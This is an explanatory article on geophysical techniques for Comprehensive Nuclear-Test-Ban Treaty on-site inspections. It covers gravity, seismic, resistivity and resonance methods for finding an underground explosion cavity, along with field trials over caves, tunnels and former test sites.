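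Gravity readings need a separate correction for terrain. A hill beside the station pulls the weight slightly upward, while a valley lacks rock that would have pulled it down, so both reduce the reading. A 1,000-tonne outcrop whose centre is 20 metres away and 5 metres higher lowers the reading by almost 4 microgals. In mountains, the team would need a detailed elevation model, especially for the ground closest to each station.

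The last two rows of the table are harder to deal with, because the team usually doesn't know how thick the soil is or how high the water table stands. A broad hollow in the bedrock with 20 extra centimetres of soil would look much like the reference cavity. A small shallow void is easier to recognise because its effect is confined to a small area. A void in rock with a radius of 1.5 metres and its centre 3 metres down produces 26 microgals directly overhead, and half that 2.3 metres to the side.

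Ranasinghe and Rowe, in *Gravimetric investigation of geological structural anomalies*, describe gravity data as ambiguous unless other information supports them. At a Nevada mesa with a tunnel complex roughly 300 metres below its top, they compared measurements from about 500 gravity stations with a model of some 1.5 billion blocks of rock. The model, which did not yet include the tunnels, reproduced the broad trends in the measurements. At that depth, a long tunnel 4 metres wide would reduce gravity on the mesa by only about 1 microgal.

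### Why gravity cannot search the whole area

A grid of stations 100 metres apart would be reasonable for finding the reference cavity. If the cavity lay under the middle of a grid square, the nearest station would be 71 metres to the side and would still register 4 of the 5.4 microgals. But covering 1,000 square kilometres would take 100,000 stations, or 2,500 crew-days if a crew can measure 40 stations a day. Finishing in 32 days would take almost 80 crews, and the whole inspection team has at most 40 people. Doubling the spacing cuts the work to 625 crew-days, but the nearest station might then register only 2 microgals.

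A gravity survey becomes much more feasible once aftershocks have narrowed the search to a circle with a radius of 300 metres. With stations 25 metres apart, the circle contains about 450 stations, which one crew could measure in 11 days. About 66 of them would lie within 115 metres of the point above the reference cavity, where the average reduction in gravity is 3.8 microgals. If each station had an independent error of 5 microgals, the error of their average would be only 0.6 microgals, so the cavity would be detectable in theory.

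Errors from soil thickness are not independent, however, because neighbouring stations often stand over the same patch of deep soil, so taking more readings does not remove them. The team would need boreholes or seismic measurements of the soil, and would also have to survey some ground outside the circle to establish the normal gravity there.

### Sending waves into the ground

In an active seismic survey, the team makes its own vibrations and uses lines of geophones, which are small seismometers, to record how they travel. The source can be a sledgehammer, a falling weight, a small explosive charge or a truck that shakes the ground through a steel plate. Koivisto, Rowlands and colleagues at the CTBTO consider active seismic surveys potentially the sharpest of the geophysical techniques for examining a site at depth.

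Sweeney and Mellors (2014), in *Application of Active Seismic and Electrical Methods*, describe a survey at the site of a 1985 Nevada test. The survey was meant to resemble what inspectors might do. They chose a fairly small vibrator truck over the large ones used in oil exploration, partly because inspectors would probably bring something similar. Explosives would have produced better data but made the work more complicated and expensive.

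At each point, the truck vibrated the ground for five seconds, raising the frequency from 10 to 100 hertz. Software can compress the resulting recording into a short pulse by matching it to the known vibration. The crew repeated each vibration three to five times so that adding up the recordings would strengthen the signal relative to random noise. The truck could also shake the ground sideways to produce shear waves, which in theory respond more strongly to fractures.

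The geophones mostly stood 30 metres apart on the first layout and 15 or 30 metres apart on the second. Five people needed one day to mark the positions, two days to lay out the equipment and one day to run the survey. The second layout took another three days. At that pace, a single crew could complete four such surveys in 32 days. The crew could check that the recorders were working but could not look at the data until it had collected the memory cards. An inspection team might therefore lose several days to a mistake in the field.

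Safety rules kept the truck at least about 250 metres from the point above the explosion, because the ground might have collapsed under a heavy vibrating vehicle. From that distance, a wave travels about 290 metres to reach the centre of the reference cavity, compared with 150 metres from directly above. Sweeney and Mellors think they might have obtained better images from directly above. Inspectors would have even more reason for caution, since they would not know where a fresh cavity was or how strong its roof might be.

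### Four ways to use the recordings

Refraction uses the first wave to arrive at each geophone. Some of the energy travels down to a faster layer, runs along it and returns to the surface, overtaking the wave that travels directly through the slower ground above. If the upper layer carries waves at 2,000 metres per second and the rock below it at 4,000, a boundary 150 metres down affects the first arrivals only beyond 520 metres from the source. The method works poorly where slower material lies below faster material, as when a cavity lies within hard rock. It is more useful for measuring the thickness of the soil, which the team needs to know to interpret its gravity data.

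Reflection uses waves that bounce off a boundary and come back. The reflected share of the amplitude depends on the difference in impedance, which is density multiplied by wave speed:

reflected share = (Z₁ − Z₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂)

If rock has a density of 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre and a wave speed of 4,000 metres per second, its boundary with water (density 1, wave speed 1,500) reflects about 75% of the wave's amplitude. A boundary with air reflects almost 100%, so a wide, flat boundary between rock and an air-filled chamber would reflect very strongly. Surveyors record each underground point with several pairs of sources and geophones, correct for the different path lengths and add the recordings together.

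Tomography combines the travel times of seismic waves along many crossing paths, much as a medical scanner combines X-rays taken from different angles. Broken rock delays the waves that pass through it, and software calculates the pattern of wave speeds that best fits the delays. But the first wave to arrive can go around a small void. If the source and the geophone are each 200 metres from the centre of the reference cavity, the detour adds only 0.7 metres, or 0.18 milliseconds, while the recorders in Nevada took one reading per millisecond. Even the surrounding zone of intense fracturing, about 30 metres in radius, would delay the first wave by little more than a millisecond.

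*Insights into the Modeling of Seismic Waves* (Esterhazy, Schneider and colleagues, 2017) shows the same problem in a simulation of a fluid-filled cavity 60 metres wide. A wave coming from below left a shadow just above the cavity, but the wavefront closed again, and about 20 metres above the roof the original wave looked undisturbed. A tomographic survey that relied on this wave at the surface would miss the cavity, although the scattered waves were still present.

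A fourth approach uses surface waves, which travel along the ground. Long wavelengths reach deeper than short ones, so the change of speed with frequency shows how stiff the ground is at different depths. The contractor in Nevada recommended a line of geophones 2.5 times as long as the target is deep, which would be 375 metres for the reference cavity. Each measurement is an average over a large volume, so surface waves are better suited to detecting a wide zone of broken rock than to finding the edges of a void.

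### Too small for a clean reflection

A 50-hertz seismic wave travelling at 4,000 metres per second has a wavelength of 80 metres, while the reference cavity is 24 metres wide. At that wavelength, a boundary 150 metres down would need to be about 155 metres across to return a full reflection, and the cavity covers only about 2% of that area. The cavity's surface is also curved, so the reflected wave spreads in all directions. Even at very high frequencies, a perfectly reflecting sphere with a 12-metre radius would return about 4% of the wave's amplitude at a distance of 150 metres.

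The wave therefore scatters off the cavity instead of producing a clean echo. Schneider and colleagues classify the scattering by comparing the cavity's circumference with the wavelength. For the reference cavity, in rock with the same wave speed, the two are equal at 53 hertz. Below that frequency, the scattered amplitude is roughly proportional to the square of the frequency.

Matching the wavelength to the width of the cavity would take about 170 hertz. Rock absorbs such high frequencies much more than low ones, because it loses a similar share of the wave's energy in each cycle:

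remaining amplitude = e^(−π × f × t / Q)

Here f is the frequency, t the travel time and Q a measure of how little the rock absorbs. The next table assumes fairly absorbent rock with a Q of 20 under 10 metres of dry soil with a Q of 10 and a wave speed of 500 metres per second. It leaves out how much the wave weakens as it spreads.

| | 50 hertz | 170 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength in the rock | 80 m | 24 m |
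| Amplitude left after 300 m in the rock | 56% | 13% |
| Amplitude left after also crossing the soil twice | 30% | 1.6% |

The thin layer of soil weakens the signal about as much as 300 metres of rock. The team could reduce this loss by placing geophones and small charges in shallow holes below the soil, but this would take more work. The truck used in Nevada produced frequencies only up to 100 hertz, where the wavelength in this rock would be 40 metres. In slower rock, the wavelengths are shorter and the cavity tends to be larger, but such rock usually absorbs more of the signal.

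Diffraction imaging is designed to find small objects that scatter seismic waves. If the source and geophone are side by side directly above a scatterer 150 metres down, the echo takes 75 milliseconds to return. If they are moved 150 metres to the side, it takes 106 milliseconds. Plotted along the survey line, the echoes form an arch, as the echoes from a buried pipe do in a radar recording. For every point underground, the software calculates the arch that a scatterer there would produce and adds up the recordings along it. If there is no scatterer at that point, the noise largely cancels out. Adding up a hundred recordings strengthens a real echo about tenfold relative to random noise.

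But at 50 hertz the image is still a blur about 40 metres across, or half a wavelength. A broken edge of a rock layer, a fault or an old mine also scatters waves, so the image alone is not enough to identify a cavity. The evidence for one would be stronger if the blur coincided with a gravity low and lay inside the aftershock cluster.

### A technique without an agreed definition

Resonance seismometry was included in the treaty at Russia's urging, but the text does not explain what it is. Russian experts gave some clarification at workshops in the late 1990s, according to *OSI Passive Seismic Experiment at the Former Nevada Test Site* (Sweeney and Harben, 2010). Sweeney and Harben understood them to mean that waves from regional and distant earthquakes make a cavity reverberate as they pass through it, and that seismometers at the surface detect the reverberation. The experts presented only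 a few examples, all from cavities whose location was already known.

Other researchers use the term much more broadly. *Modeling and observations for Resonance Seismometry* (Schneider, Esterhazy and colleagues, 2018) includes passive seismic searches for other underground disturbances. Experts who met at the CTBTO in November 2015 listed candidates for testing, and *Resonance Seismometry*, a conference poster by Schneider, Esterhazy and colleagues (2017), summarises their list. The next table shows the main candidates. A spall zone consists of layers near the surface that the shock wave lifts and lets fall.

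| What the team would measure | Waves it would use | What might cause the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp peaks at certain frequencies | Distant earthquakes or background vibrations | Resonance of the cavity, rubble or spall layer |
| Stronger background vibrations near the explosion site | Background vibrations | Processes around the chimney, or changes near the surface |
| Ratio of horizontal to vertical motion | Background vibrations | Spall zone, or deeper broken rock |
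| Speed of surface waves | Background vibrations or an artificial source | Spall zone, or deeper broken rock |
| Scattered, delayed or converted waves | Local, regional and distant earthquakes | Cavity, rubble and fractures |
| Changes over days or weeks | Background vibrations | Healing fractures, returning groundwater |

Only the first row describes resonance of the void in the ordinary sense. The second and third can involve signals that start near the surface and are unrelated to a void. The disagreement continues. The conference abstract *The Onset-Delay-Method for Resonance Seismometry* (2025) calls the technique "only vaguely defined" and includes artificial sources among the signals that inspectors could analyse.

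### How a cavity would ring

A wave that hits a cavity sets the gas or liquid inside it in motion. This motion travels back and forth between the walls, and at certain frequencies the reflections reinforce one another. For a sphere with rigid walls, Schneider and colleagues give these frequencies as

f = j × v / (2π × R)

where v is the speed of sound inside the cavity, R its radius and j one of a fixed series of numbers, the lowest of which is 2.08. With the authors' values of 300 metres per second for gas and 1,400 for water, the reference cavity would first resonate at about 8 hertz if filled with gas and at 39 hertz if flooded. Sound travels faster in hot gas, so the frequencies of a fresh cavity would be higher and would fall as it cooled.

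Inspectors cannot determine the cavity's size from the frequency alone, because the resonances of a flooded cavity with a radius of 56 metres would also start at about 8 hertz. The shape of the peak helps to distinguish the two cases. Schneider and colleagues calculated the complete wave field around a perfect sphere with a radius of 30 metres and found that gas and liquid behave very differently.

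The walls of a gas-filled cavity reflect almost all of the sound back inside because gas is so much lighter than rock. The cavity rings for a long time and produces tall, narrow peaks, but very little energy gets out. The peaks inside were about 100,000 times as high as those in the surrounding rock, and in the calculated seismograms the ringing was too weak to see without magnification. More energy escapes from a liquid-filled cavity, so the echoes are strong enough to see outside, but they die away quickly, and the peaks are broad and low.

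Friction in the gas weakens the ringing further. With realistic values for air, the peaks were hardly visible above 20 hertz. If the same limit applied to the reference cavity, only its four lowest resonances would be detectable, at about 8, 13, 18 and 18 hertz. A longer recording makes narrow peaks easier to see. In a 30-second window, the peaks appeared only after filtering, while in a one-hour window they were visible without it.

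The calculations also suggest how to distinguish ringing from ordinary scattering. As an observer moves away from the cavity, the broad pattern of scattered waves shifts in frequency, while the resonances stay at the same frequencies and so form straight lines in a plot of frequency against position. Machinery can also produce such lines. The Vienna group found sharp peaks in recordings made above a Finnish mine, but they turned out to be man-made.

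### From a perfect sphere to broken rock

A real explosion leaves an irregular cavity, rubble and fractures below a surface that reflects waves. The exact formulas for how seismic waves interact with a cavity assume a perfect sphere in uniform rock, so researchers instead use computers to simulate the wave in small steps through a model of the ground. Esterhazy and colleagues first tested their program on a sphere, where they could compare its results with the exact answer.

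The wave had a frequency of about 67 hertz and a length of 60 metres, equal to the width of the cavity. The cavity reflected about 75% of the wave at first contact, the same share as in the earlier calculation for rock and water. The rest entered the fluid and bounced around inside, losing about a quarter of its strength to the rock at each contact. In this simple picture, a wave that crosses the cavity every 40 milliseconds retains 6% of its initial strength after ten reflections, or 0.4 seconds.

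The program reproduced the waves outside the cavity well, apart from small errors that grew with time. The researchers had to use a coarser grid than they wanted, because covering a cube only 600 metres wide at full detail would have taken more than a billion points and 125,000 time steps. Their result makes the program more trustworthy, but it does not show whether inspectors could pick out the scattered waves in a noisy field recording. The simulated cavity also had nearly 16 times the volume of the reference cavity.

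Kristek, Kristeková and colleagues in Bratislava have built more realistic models. They reviewed the literature and simulated sites with a cavity, a chimney with a void at the top, a crushed zone, a fractured zone and a free surface. These features matter because a collapse may destroy the open chamber on which the Vienna theory of resonance depends. Rubble would break up the internal reflections, although an open void at the top of the chimney might still resonate at a higher frequency.

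The same group has developed a method that does not require the analyst to recognise individual resonances. Kristek's *The Finite-Interval Spectral Power* describes mapping the strength of background vibrations in a limited frequency range, measured at separate points above a suspected cavity. Inspectors could in principle move one seismometer from point to point, and the points need not form a regular grid. Footsteps, cars and wind could distort the map, so the group also wrote software that selects undisturbed stretches of the recordings.

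### The dispute over whether it works

Field results are mixed. Sweeney and Harben found no clear difference between recordings made near the site of a 1964 Nevada test and those from undisturbed ground. Mellors, Matzel and Sweeney placed eight seismometers around the site of a Nevada test and also saw no clear resonance (*Using Passive Seismic Methods to Detect Underground Cavities*, 2015). But Kristekova, Kristek and colleagues applied the Bratislava method to recordings from above a natural cavern (*Detection of the deep cavern at the Felsopeteny, Hungary site*, 2020), and Kristek regards this work as validating the method.

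Sweeney and Harben convincingly explain their negative result. A wave from an earthquake tens of kilometres away travels through the damaged rock for only a tiny part of its path. Differences in the soil below each seismometer, how the crew installed it and natural variation in the rock can change the recording more than the damage does.

The waves from distant earthquakes are also too long to scatter strongly from a cavity. Much of their energy arrives at around 1 hertz, where waves in hard rock are 4 kilometres long. Scattering from the reference cavity would be nearly 3,000 times weaker at that frequency than at 53 hertz. Methods that use small local earthquakes and background vibrations are more promising, because these sources contain more energy at useful frequencies.

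Some researchers still think earthquakes could help with the search. Sweeney and Harben describe Belyashov's work at Semipalatinsk, which looks for earthquake P waves that convert to slower S waves in the damaged zone. If a wave converted 150 metres down, with P waves travelling at 4,000 metres per second and S waves at 2,310, the S wave would reach the surface 27 milliseconds after the unconverted P wave. Analysts could calculate the depth from this delay if they could distinguish the conversion from those at ordinary rock boundaries. Sweeney and Harben could not test the idea because their instruments recorded only vertical motion, but they recommended trying it.

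The onset-delay method also uses regional and distant earthquakes, and its developers want it to locate the test site to within a few metres. That is very ambitious, because a vertical wave that travelled 20% more slowly through 60 metres of rubble would arrive less than 4 milliseconds late, and energy passing through the intact rock on either side would partly hide the delay.

The negative results from Nevada do not rule out the technique for a recent explosion, because Sweeney and Harben made their recordings almost 46 years after the explosion they studied. They suggest that newly damaged rock might still produce a faint background of vibrations between 2 and 15 hertz after individual aftershocks have become too weak to detect. Inspectors could use these vibrations to find the site whether or not the cavity resonated. However, the range includes the first two resonances of a gas-filled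 reference cavity, so the vibrations might be hard to distinguish from cavity resonance.

The positive results are also of limited use for inspections, because the teams knew that a cavity was there. In a fairer test, analysts would receive recordings from several sites, some with a cavity and some without, and have to tell which was which. Until they can do that reliably, a team with only 32 days would be wise to put gravity and active seismic surveys first. With little extra work, it could still analyse the background vibrations that its aftershock network has already recorded.

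This overlap raises a legal question, because paragraph 69 of the Protocol lists aftershock monitoring and resonance seismometry separately and allows only the first in the initial period. Yet both may use the same seismometers and the same recordings. An inspected state could object if analysts searched the early data for a cavity before the continuation period began. The lack of a definition might also help inspectors, since a new passive method could count as resonance seismometry without a treaty amendment, unless the inspected state insisted on the narrow Russian meaning.

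## What tests over known caves, tunnels and old test sites showed

Field trials are needed to confirm that geophysical methods work as calculations predict, so researchers have surveyed places where they already knew what lay underground. Some used caves, mines and tunnels as stand-ins for an explosion cavity, and others went to the sites of real nuclear tests.

The results vary a lot in strength. A direct detection is a signal distinctive enough to lead analysts to the target without a map. Often, though, the signal appears where the map shows the target, but analysts without the map could have attributed it to something else or overlooked it. Inspectors will have no map of the cavity, so a match of this kind is weak evidence that they would find it.

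### Caves in the Austrian Alps

In September 2022, the CTBTO spent 12 days testing its methods over limestone caves in Styria, its first such test in mountains. The caves were 5 to 15 metres wide and 40 to 350 metres deep. Crews worked along three survey lines, but difficult access limited where they could put their instruments. One of the seismic lines had a gap of more than 60 metres.

Resistivity tomography gave the clearest results, as Gaya-Pique, Motschka and colleagues report in *Results of 2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Non-Seismic Geophysical Techniques*. The crew used 64 electrodes on a 630-metre line and again on a 315-metre line. Some patches of high resistivity matched shallow caves. Gaya-Pique and colleagues call this "direct detection" in their summary, but in the caption to one image they describe only "possible shallow caves".

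A cave's shape strongly affects how much it changes the measured resistivity. In the simple model used earlier for the reference cavity, a round cave 15 metres wide and centred 40 metres down would change the resistivity by only about 0.7%, while a long passage of the same width and depth, crossing under the line, would change it by about 7%. Tomography could therefore find a cave passage at that depth and still miss a round cavity. The deepest caves were out of range. If the useful depth is about a sixth of a line's length, the two lines reached about 105 and 50 metres.

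The gravity survey went badly. The crew took 20 readings at each station, with stations every 5 metres along a 205-metre line, and still had to discard the data from a third of the line. Gaya-Pique and colleagues recommended testing a newer gravimeter. In principle, the survey could have detected the largest of the shallow caves, since a round cave 15 metres wide and 40 metres down would reduce gravity by about 18 microgals. A cave 5 metres wide at the same depth would reduce it by less than 1 microgal.

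For the active seismic survey, a machine dropped a weight seven or eight times at each of 172 points on the first line, and 241 recorders stood 2.5 metres apart. In *Results of 2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Seismic Techniques*, Koivisto, Brodic and colleagues report "some indications" of a deeper cave from the reflections and a possible sign of shallow caves from the surface waves, neither of which is a direct detection.

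Other stations, 22 on one line and 19 on another, recorded background vibrations. The vibrations were unusual in some places, which Kristekova (2025), in *Identification of Cavities in Karst Areas Using Seismic Ambient Noise*, attributes to caves, variations in the local geology, or both. She reports that the findings agreed well with the electrical and active seismic results, but this agreement is only modest evidence of caves, because a change in the rock could affect all three methods at the same spot.

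The map of the caves, which dates from 1987, also has limits. A later presentation gives the caves' depths as 60 to 450 metres instead of 40 to 350. Limestone can also contain unmapped caves, so a signal from supposedly solid rock is not necessarily a false alarm.

### Above the Channel Tunnel

In May 2023, the CTBTO tested the methods again on a farm near Folkestone in England, this time above the Channel Tunnel, whose position engineers know precisely. Its two rail tunnels are 7.6 metres wide and 30 metres apart, and run through chalk marl, a soft, clay-rich limestone, about 90 metres down.

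The active seismic survey detected the tunnels. An electrically driven vibrator swept from 6 to 160 hertz three times at each of 139 points, and 276 recorders spaced 1.5 metres apart picked up the waves. Koivisto and colleagues report direct diffractions from the tunnels in both P waves and S waves. This is the most convincing detection in any of the trials, because two types of wave that travel at different speeds indicated the same location for the tunnels.

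Refraction could not detect the tunnels at that depth because the waves arriving first had not travelled deep enough to reach them, as Brodic, Koivisto and Labak note in *Automated workflows for rapid understanding of ACT and RES imaging potential*. Those waves did provide a good picture of the ground near the surface, which helped to correct the reflection data.

Brodic and colleagues also looked for echoes in 18 hours of background vibrations. They found possible diffractions in the same place as in the survey that used the vibrator. But the background vibrations depended on how close a station was to the tunnel and on the traffic inside it. Trains shake the rock around the tunnel, and an explosion cavity has no comparable source of vibration, so this result may not carry over to an inspection.

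With the newer gravimeter, the crew measured gravity at 47 points, 20 metres apart. Gaya-Pique and colleagues describe the anomaly they found as "consistent with" the tunnels. If the chalk marl has a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, the two tunnels together should reduce gravity by about 29 microgals, more than five times the signal from the reference cavity. A spherical cavity as wide as one of the tunnels and at the same depth would reduce it by only 0.4 microgals.

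Resistivity tomography mapped the rock layers in detail, but the posters report no direct detection of the tunnels with this method. The longer line had 128 electrodes and stretched just over a kilometre, so it reached deep enough to cover the tunnels. However, two empty tubes of this size would change the measured resistivity by only about 0.7%, less than a team could reliably recognise.

A tunnel is also easier to cross than a cavity, because a single survey line at right angles to a long tunnel is bound to pass over it. A team would need about a dozen parallel lines to be sure of passing within 25 metres of a cavity somewhere in a circle with a 300-metre radius.

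### Hungarian voids and the Slovak caves

A natural, nearly round cavern in a clay mine at Felsőpetény, in northern Hungary, is a better stand-in for an explosion cavity. It is 28 to 30 metres wide and 25 to 28 metres high, and its roof is about 70 metres below the surface. Its volume is about 1.6 times that of the reference cavity, and its centre is little more than half as deep.

In September 2019, a team recorded background vibrations for almost seven days at 55 points over the cavern, about 50 metres apart. Kristekova, Kristek and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of the deep cavern at the Felsőpetény, Hungary site*, selected six quiet hours on a Saturday evening, discarded faulty stations and mapped the strength of the vibrations between 5 and 30 hertz. The horizontal vibrations were strongest above the cavern, and the pattern was still visible, though less distinct, without the station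 directly overhead. The points covered about 0.18 square kilometres, not much less than the area inspectors might still have to search after locating aftershocks.

However, when the researchers included frequencies down to 2 hertz, the centre of the pattern moved about 60 metres southeast. A vertical borehole at the new centre would miss the cavern's wall by about 45 metres. Kristekova and colleagues had a physical reason to prefer the narrower range, since low frequencies respond more to structures much larger than the cavern. But they chose it by inspecting the recordings, at a site where they already knew the cavern's location. They also could not explain why the vertical vibrations showed no such pattern.

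Labak, Kovacs and Hegedus (2020), in *S-wave reflection imaging of a tectonically determined cavern*, surveyed a line above the same cavern with a vibrator that reached 200 hertz. Together with electrical tomography, the survey produced a clear picture of the disturbed rock around the cavern. Their signals penetrated as far as 250 metres, but they might not have detected a cavity at that depth, because a void 28 metres wide returns a much weaker echo than a broad rock layer.

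A more elaborate analysis was less conclusive. Mathew, MacBeth and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Advanced Seismic Waveform Inversion for Detection of Underground Cavities*, used data from nearby Romhány, probably recorded over the same cavern. They adjusted a model of the ground until it reproduced both the shape of the recorded waves and their travel times. The resulting model had a zone where waves travelled slowly in about the right place, but perhaps at the wrong depth. They used only frequencies up to 10 hertz, so in rock with a wave speed of 2,000 metres per second, the shortest wavelength would be 200 metres, eight times the cavern's width.

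Shallow targets can also be hard to detect. *Experimental S-wave data acquisition and processing above a tunnel*, by Bujdosó, Gúthy and colleagues, describes surveys of a Hungarian railway tunnel about 5 metres wide. Where the roof was 10 metres down, P-wave tomography revealed the tunnel, along with a fault and a zone of weak rock that could have looked suspicious without a map. On another line, where the roof was 14 metres down, S-wave reflections showed only a disturbed zone. The survey could not resolve anything narrower than about 7 metres.

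A 2024 training exercise in the forested hills near Gyöngyös, also in Hungary, used old mine workings 100 to 200 metres deep. The crew struck the ground with a sledgehammer along a line of 181 recorders. Brodic and colleagues found that the seismic velocity changed abruptly near the known workings and that a reflection became less continuous there. A change of rock could have caused both effects. They found no clear sign of the workings in 42 hours of background vibrations.

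The CTBTO held its latest field test in October 2025 over the Čachtice caves in western Slovakia, which are more than 4 kilometres long and up to 100 metres deep. Crews surveyed four lines using active seismic, resonance and electrical methods, mainly to improve their procedures before the next large exercise. On two 400-metre lines, they compared ordinary recorders with a fibre-optic cable, which can detect vibrations along its length. The CTBTO says such cables might be faster to deploy but need more testing, partly because their sensitivity depends on how crews install them. In its account of the test, the CTBTO does not say whether any method found the caves.

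### Surveys at the Nevada test site

An underground nuclear explosion leaves melted rock, a crushed zone and often a chimney. Caves lack these features, so the US programme described in *An Overview of Comprehensive Inspection Technologies Under Investigation* tried seismic, gravity, electrical, magnetic and optical methods at former nuclear test sites. Its two main sites in Nevada were those of Salut, a 1985 test in tuff about 600 metres deep, and Tiny Tot, a 1965 test in granite.

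Salut left no crater. Besides the gravity low mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues found a shallow zone where seismic waves travelled slowly, and signs of deeper ones. Magnetic data showed steel casings and pipes, and electromagnetic data showed clear signals from casings and surface cables. The United States had no reason to remove this metal after a declared test, so the survey doesn't show how much would remain after a secret one.

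The researchers also knew far more about Salut than inspectors would know about a suspected site. *Evaluation of Cavity Collapse and Surface Crater Formation at the Salut Test* reviews the test's records for the programme and compares Salut with 12 nearby tests, including their rock layers and how their cavities collapsed. Without such records, it would be harder to tell whether the same gravity low came from an explosion or ordinary geology.

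*Analysis of Seismic Ambient Noise for Resonance Seismometry OSI Technique* (Kristekova, Kristek and Moczo, 2025) analyses background vibrations recorded at Tiny Tot during experiments after the explosion, which took place about 111 metres down. Faulty instruments or interference made many of the recordings unusable. The researchers mapped the vibrations between 17 and 24 hertz, a much narrower range than at Felsőpetény. They conclude from Tiny Tot and three other sites that the method "has the potential" to locate cavities. They give Tiny Tot's yield as 20 kilotons, which is probably an upper limit, because an explosion that large would be hard to contain at 111 metres.

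Two earlier searches at Nevada test sites had found no clear resonance. Onyango, Abbott and colleagues explain in *Dense seismic array study of a legacy underground nuclear test* (2021) that seismic waves crossing such a site are difficult to interpret because the damaged rock is so uneven.

### Damaged rock at Semipalatinsk

Researchers at Semipalatinsk had more success looking for the wide zone of damage above an explosion instead of the cavity. In 1997, a team surveyed an area where the Soviet Union had carried out nuclear tests in 14 boreholes between 1972 and 1987. They fired chemical charges of up to 40 kilograms every 500 metres along eight parallel 6-kilometre lines and recorded the refracted waves every 125 metres.

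*Subsurface technogenic seismic heterogeneities at the places of the underground nuclear explosions* (Belyashov, Suvorov and Melnik, 2020) traces zones of rock where seismic waves travel more slowly, down to a depth of 150 metres and up to 250 metres to the side of the point above an explosion. P waves were up to 1 kilometre per second slower in these zones, and S waves were up to 0.5 kilometres per second slower. Where boreholes were close together, the zones merged into areas 4 to 5 kilometres wide. The damage was still measurable at least ten years after the last of these explosions.

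Two findings suggest that the explosions caused the slow zones. The pattern of fractures followed the positions of the nuclear charges, with no obvious link to the geology. P waves had also slowed proportionally less than S waves. According to the published values, P waves travelled about 2.1 times as fast as S waves after the explosions, compared with 1.8 times in rock samples taken from the boreholes beforehand. This second finding is weaker evidence because small samples tend to lack the larger natural cracks of the surrounding rock. Natural faults and weathering can also slow P waves in Semipalatinsk granite by about as much as the explosions did.

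*Subsurface signatures, detected by active seismic surveys at the Semipalatinsk Test site* (Belyashov, 2019) argues that inspectors use too simple a model if they look for an empty cavity surrounded by crushed rock. In Belyashov's surveys, the spall zone near the surface reached an average depth of 85 metres, with more fractured rock below it down to about 150 metres. He thinks the spall zone can reveal both the position and the yield of an explosion. *Application of Geophysical Techniques in Identifying UNE Signatures at Semipalatinsk Test Site* (Belyashov, Shaitorov and Yefremov, 2014), an earlier study of a single borehole, also reported spall, faults and fractured rock.

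This zone is a promising target for inspectors because it is shallow and much wider than the cavity. A slow zone 500 metres wide would be hard to miss with survey lines 500 metres apart. But the spall zone's thickness depends on the yield, and a small test would leave less damage. If a 35-kiloton explosion damaged rock out to 250 metres and the distance grew with the cube root of the yield, a one-kiloton explosion would damage rock out to only about 75 metres. The team would then need survey lines no more than about 150 metres apart.

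### How deep each method reached

| Method | Target | Depth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic and electromagnetic surveys | Steel casings, pipes and cables at Salut, Nevada | At or near the surface | Direct detection |
| Resistivity tomography | Austrian caves, 5 to 15 m wide | Shallow caves, from about 40 m | Researchers claim direct detection of some |
| Resistivity tomography | Channel Tunnel, two tubes 7.6 m wide | 90 m | Geology mapped, no direct detection reported |
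| Gravity | Austrian caves | 40 to 350 m | Much of the data unusable, no detection reported |
| Gravity | Channel Tunnel | 90 m | Agrees with known target |
| Gravity | Explosion site at Salut | About 600 m | Clear low in the known area |
| Active seismic, P-wave tomography | Hungarian railway tunnel, 5 m wide | 10 m | Tunnel visible, along with natural features |
| Active seismic, S-wave reflection | The same railway tunnel | 14 m | Disturbed zone only |
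| Active seismic, S-wave reflection | Hungarian cavern, about 28 m wide | 70 m to the roof | Disturbed rock around the cavern visible |
| Active seismic, waveform inversion | Probably the same cavern | 70 m | Slow zone, depth uncertain |
| Active seismic, diffractions | Channel Tunnel | 90 m | Direct detection |
| Active seismic, reflection | Hungarian mine workings | 100 to 200 m | Ambiguous change near known target |
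| Active seismic, reflection | Deeper Austrian cave | Within 350 m | "Some indications" |
| Active seismic, refraction | Damaged rock at Semipalatinsk | Down to 150 m | Wide slow zones around known explosion sites |
| Background vibrations | Hungarian cavern | 70 m to the roof | Located, but 60 m off with another frequency range |
| Background vibrations | Channel Tunnel | 90 m | Possible echoes, but trains were running |
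| Background vibrations | Hungarian mine workings | 100 to 200 m | No clear sign |

The deepest void these surveys detected directly was the Channel Tunnel, at 90 metres. Gravity measurements picked up a signal over a much deeper explosion at Salut, but from a target larger than the reference cavity. None of the trials shows that a team could find a round, empty cavity 24 metres wide at 150 metres. The Semipalatinsk results are more encouraging, if inspectors look for broken rock above the cavity and the explosion was large enough to leave a wide zone of it.

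### What knowing the answer does to the evidence

Because the researchers already knew about the targets, they could plan their lines to cross them and choose spacings to suit their size and depth. In Austria, they doubled the number of source points where the seismic line crossed the known caves. Inspectors would have to spread the same effort evenly over the search area or guess where to concentrate it.

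Knowing where the target is can also affect the analysis. Researchers may try several frequency ranges, filters or wave speeds, and the settings that put the anomaly over the target naturally look best. Even honest researchers can make a method look more accurate than it is this way. This is less of a concern for the Channel Tunnel diffractions than for the maps of background vibrations, because the diffractions have a characteristic shape and appear with two types of wave.

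The trials also provide little evidence about false alarms, since almost every survey line crossed a known feature. Suppose a method flags 80% of real cavities and 10% of places without one. If a team surveys 50 places, one of which hides a cavity, it should expect about five false alarms and at most one real find. A trial conducted only over a cavity would measure the 80% detection rate but not the 10% false-alarm rate.

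The CTBTO could use existing data to run a version of the fairer test suggested earlier for resonance seismometry. Its staff already invite other researchers to work on the data from 2022 and 2023. They could remove the coordinates, cut the survey lines into sections with and without a tunnel beneath them, and ask outside analysts to identify which are which. The Channel Tunnel data would suit this better than the Austrian data, because nobody can be certain that a stretch of Alpine limestone contains no caves.

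## Combining the results and deciding where to drill

An inspection would turn up far more anomalies than a team could drill into. Aftershock clusters, gravity lows, buried steel and disturbed soil would appear on the team's map, and most would have innocent causes. The team would have to decide which ones to investigate in its remaining days.

### A search led by questions

To combine results and decide where to drill, the CTBTO uses a method it calls information-led search. According to the CTBTO's *On-site Inspection Procedures and Methodology*, the team poses questions about zones within the inspection area and plans field missions that could answer them. It ranks the missions, assigns people and equipment, carries them out and records the findings on a shared digital map. It then reassesses all its information and revises the plan. Kuang's *Overview of Inspection Team Functionality and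 Field Team Functionality* (2023) presents this process as three cycles, for logic, decisions and operations, that guide the team's daily work.

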